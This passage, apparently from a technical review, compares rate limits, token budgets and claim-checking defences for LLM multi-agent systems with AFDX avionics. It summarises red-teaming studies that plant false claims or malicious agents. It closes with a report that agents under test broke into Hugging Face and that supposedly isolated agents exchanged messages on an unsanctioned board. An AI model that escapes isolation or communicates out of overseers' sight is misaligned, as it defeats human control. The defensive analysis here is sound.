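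| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

The failure rate probably jumps from 0% to 100% between five and ten agents because the agents share the limit. Ten agents that advance at the same speed all reach the limit before any of them has finished, and each fails at its first rejection. HiveMind makes them wait, so they take longer, but most of them finish.

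In the simulation without HiveMind, 8 of 11 agents died, compared with 3 of 11 in the real incident that prompted it. Random errors alone could account for much of the difference. If each call has a 13% chance of failing and the agent cannot retry, an agent that makes ten calls finishes only about a quarter of the time, even when no other agent is using the server. HiveMind's benefit would therefore be smaller for agents that already retry failed calls.

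Agyemang and colleagues argue that letting each agent retry on its own is a poor substitute, because ten agents rejected at once may all retry at the same time. This is plausible, but they did not test agents that retry on their own.

The test with eleven agents was also run with parts of HiveMind switched off. Without retries, 7 of the 11 died. With admission control alone, 9 died, no better than the 8 that died without HiveMind. The complete system lost no agents, and removing only admission control or only rate tracking did not change that. But the complete system lost two agents in the main test of the same scenario, so differences of one or two agents mean little. The effect of retries is large enough that it is probably real.

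In a test with real models on local servers, no agents failed with or without HiveMind, because the servers queued excess requests. The test showed only that HiveMind added less than 3 milliseconds per request. Agyemang and colleagues list a large trial with a cloud provider as future work.

None of these tests included an agent that sent far more than its share. They are evidence that spacing out requests helps healthy agents, as shaping does in an AFDX end system, but they provide almost no evidence on policing, which has to work when the sender is faulty.

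### Budgets for a runaway agent

Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, describe a method for coordinating programming agents. They report that one agent ran out of control and used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it, and they propose token budgets with steps at 80%, 90% and 100%.

The budgets are a recommendation, and Carbowitz and Kumar's four experiments did not measure how well a budget would stop a runaway agent. They measured scheduling, planning, quality checks and human review. For example, checking both the plan and the finished code reduced defects from 0.34 to 0.20 per task.

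HiveMind does have token budgets. It warns an agent at 85% of its budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. Agyemang and colleagues did not test the budgets separately either.

Agyemang and colleagues put a normal session at between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the highest price they use is $15 per million input tokens. These figures suggest that a budget of 500,000 tokens would have stopped the runaway agent after $7.50 without interrupting normal work.

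HiveMind's budget covers the agent's whole run and, unlike an AFDX account, does not refill, so the agent can use it all in the first few minutes. The budget limits cost well but does little to prevent sudden overload. Preventing that requires a separate limit on tokens or requests per minute.

Per-agent limits were still uncommon in April 2026. Agyemang and colleagues compared Claude Code with LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, four frameworks for building agents. None of the five limited simultaneous requests or had token budgets, and only LangChain and Semantic Kernel had even partial rate limiting.

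Model providers limit traffic, but agents that use the same account key share the allowance. HiveMind's default settings are based on limits of 50 requests and 80,000 tokens a minute for Anthropic, and 60 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute for OpenAI. At 80,000 tokens a minute, a runaway agent could still spend $15 in twelve and a half minutes, while the other agents on the account got little done.

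### When a message is lost or cut short

A gateway that enforces a budget will sometimes reject a message that another agent needs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of losing such messages in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They gave groups of agents 100 tasks, including shopping, website administration and software repair, and deliberately dropped, delayed or altered messages between them. They ran the tasks more than 29,000 times in all.

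Success depended on whether the agents could get the lost information another way. In the administration tasks, when the lost message contained the result of a tool call, the agents could often make another call, and between 35% and 79% of the tasks still succeeded. In three of the other four kinds of task, the agents never asked again and every task failed.

A second path helped when the final handoff of evidence was lost. Without the second path, all the administration tasks failed. When the agent that collected the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the decision, 94% to 100% succeeded. AFDX uses duplicate networks for the same reason. The second path made almost no difference when an earlier message was lost, because it carried only the final evidence.

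Zhou and colleagues found that failures caused by incomplete messages were harder to notice than those caused by missing ones. Among the failures for which they had complete records, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% for altered messages and none for a lost final handoff. A gateway should therefore reject an oversized message rather than cut it to fit, because cutting it could cause an error that nobody notices.

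Some of these silent failures may be less serious than they sound. In one example, the final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the task as failed because the evidence for the answer was missing.

### A false statement within the budget

An agent can also pass on a complete message that contains a wrong statement. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads expected sales of 10,500 units as 105,000. A second agent orders the materials, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books the trucks. The messages are neither longer nor more frequent than they would have been with the right number.

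Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured this kind of spread in six widely used agent frameworks, with three or four agents in each. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. Every agent did in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in LangChain. Including an agent to review the others' work did not reliably stop the spread.

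In the two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a false claim that started with the central agent reached every agent. When the claim started with an ordinary agent, it reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. If k of the agents whose messages an agent reads already hold the claim, the chance that it adopts the claim in the next round is

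1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

where β is the chance of picking it up from one agent. For five agents that all read one another's messages, they estimated β at 0.37. One such neighbour therefore gives a 37% chance of adoption, and three give 75%. The chance that an agent later drops the claim was only 2.5% per round. To estimate these values, they used a random codeword instead of a false claim, so β measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe it.

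Limiting which agents can message one another reduces k. A rate limit changes neither k nor β and can only make the rounds take longer. In a chain of four agents, a claim reaches the last agent in three messages, which a limit of five calls a second would allow in under a second.

Based on the model, Xie and colleagues also expect a small error to grow if β × ρ is greater than the chance of dropping it, where ρ is calculated from the network of connections. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4 and the condition clearly holds. For a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the rule predicts no growth. But the codeword reached 92% of the agents in their chain, so the rule is unsafe as a test of whether a chain can spread errors.

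The figures of 89% to 100% probably overstate how far accidental errors spread, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result, although in the worst case it did in 46.7% of runs. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security matter raised the share of affected runs to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI.

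### What it takes to stop a false statement

Xie and colleagues then compared defences in three of the frameworks. Their own defence splits each message into separate claims and checks them against earlier confirmed claims and, in some cases, outside evidence. It sends false claims back to the agent for correction. The table gives averages over all the attacks.

| What the defence checks | Runs without the false claim in the result | Runs that also gave a usable result | Tokens per usable result without the false claim |
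| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own work, by the agent itself | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Permitted routes between agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Separate claims, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Separate claims, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The route check is the closest match to AFDX's fixed list of virtual links. It kept the false claim out of most results, but usually by preventing the agents from producing a usable result. A list that fitted the task better might prevent fewer usable results, but it would still pass a false claim sent along a permitted route.

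Checking separate claims worked much better, but the strictest setting used more than four times as many tokens per usable result as the route check. The defence also needs a reliable knowledge base to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own for the test, so the defence might do worse on subjects without one.

The defence has to be able to stop a message, as a bus guardian can, as well as detect the false claim in it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocked a claim or sent it back, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim.

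### Are shared message pools the most vulnerable?

In a shared pool, every agent can read what every other agent writes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, calls this the layout most vulnerable to cascades. The finding comes from *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), which makes a narrower claim.

Chen and colleagues set up groups of five agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, replaced one agent in each group with a malicious one, and gave the groups harmful medical requests. Another AI agent scored the replies against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Chen and colleagues describe the shared pool as "highly susceptible" and a decentralised network as more resilient. They measured how safe the replies were, but did not count how many agents adopted a false claim.

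The scoring may also have disadvantaged the shared pool. Chen and colleagues scored the pool's whole discussion, but in groups with a leader they scored only the leader's verdict. The malicious agent's own messages could therefore lower the pool's score even if no other agent believed them. The comparison with the decentralised network is fairer because they scored that network's whole discussion too.

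Other experiments rank the layouts differently. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) finds that a chain is the most vulnerable layout when an attacker intercepts messages, because a change to one agent's messages affects every agent after it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, errors spread fastest where the agents shared one conversation, but errors also eventually reached nearly every agent in the chains. The evidence supports limiting which agents can read a message, but it does not show that shared pools are always the worst layout.

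### A channel that nobody listed

All these experiments assume that researchers know which channels the agents use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

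That averages only about 58 per agent, so even a strict budget might have allowed most of this traffic. A budget on the agents' listed channels also would not have counted messages on the board. AFDX doesn't have this gap, because an end system can reach the network only through the switches.
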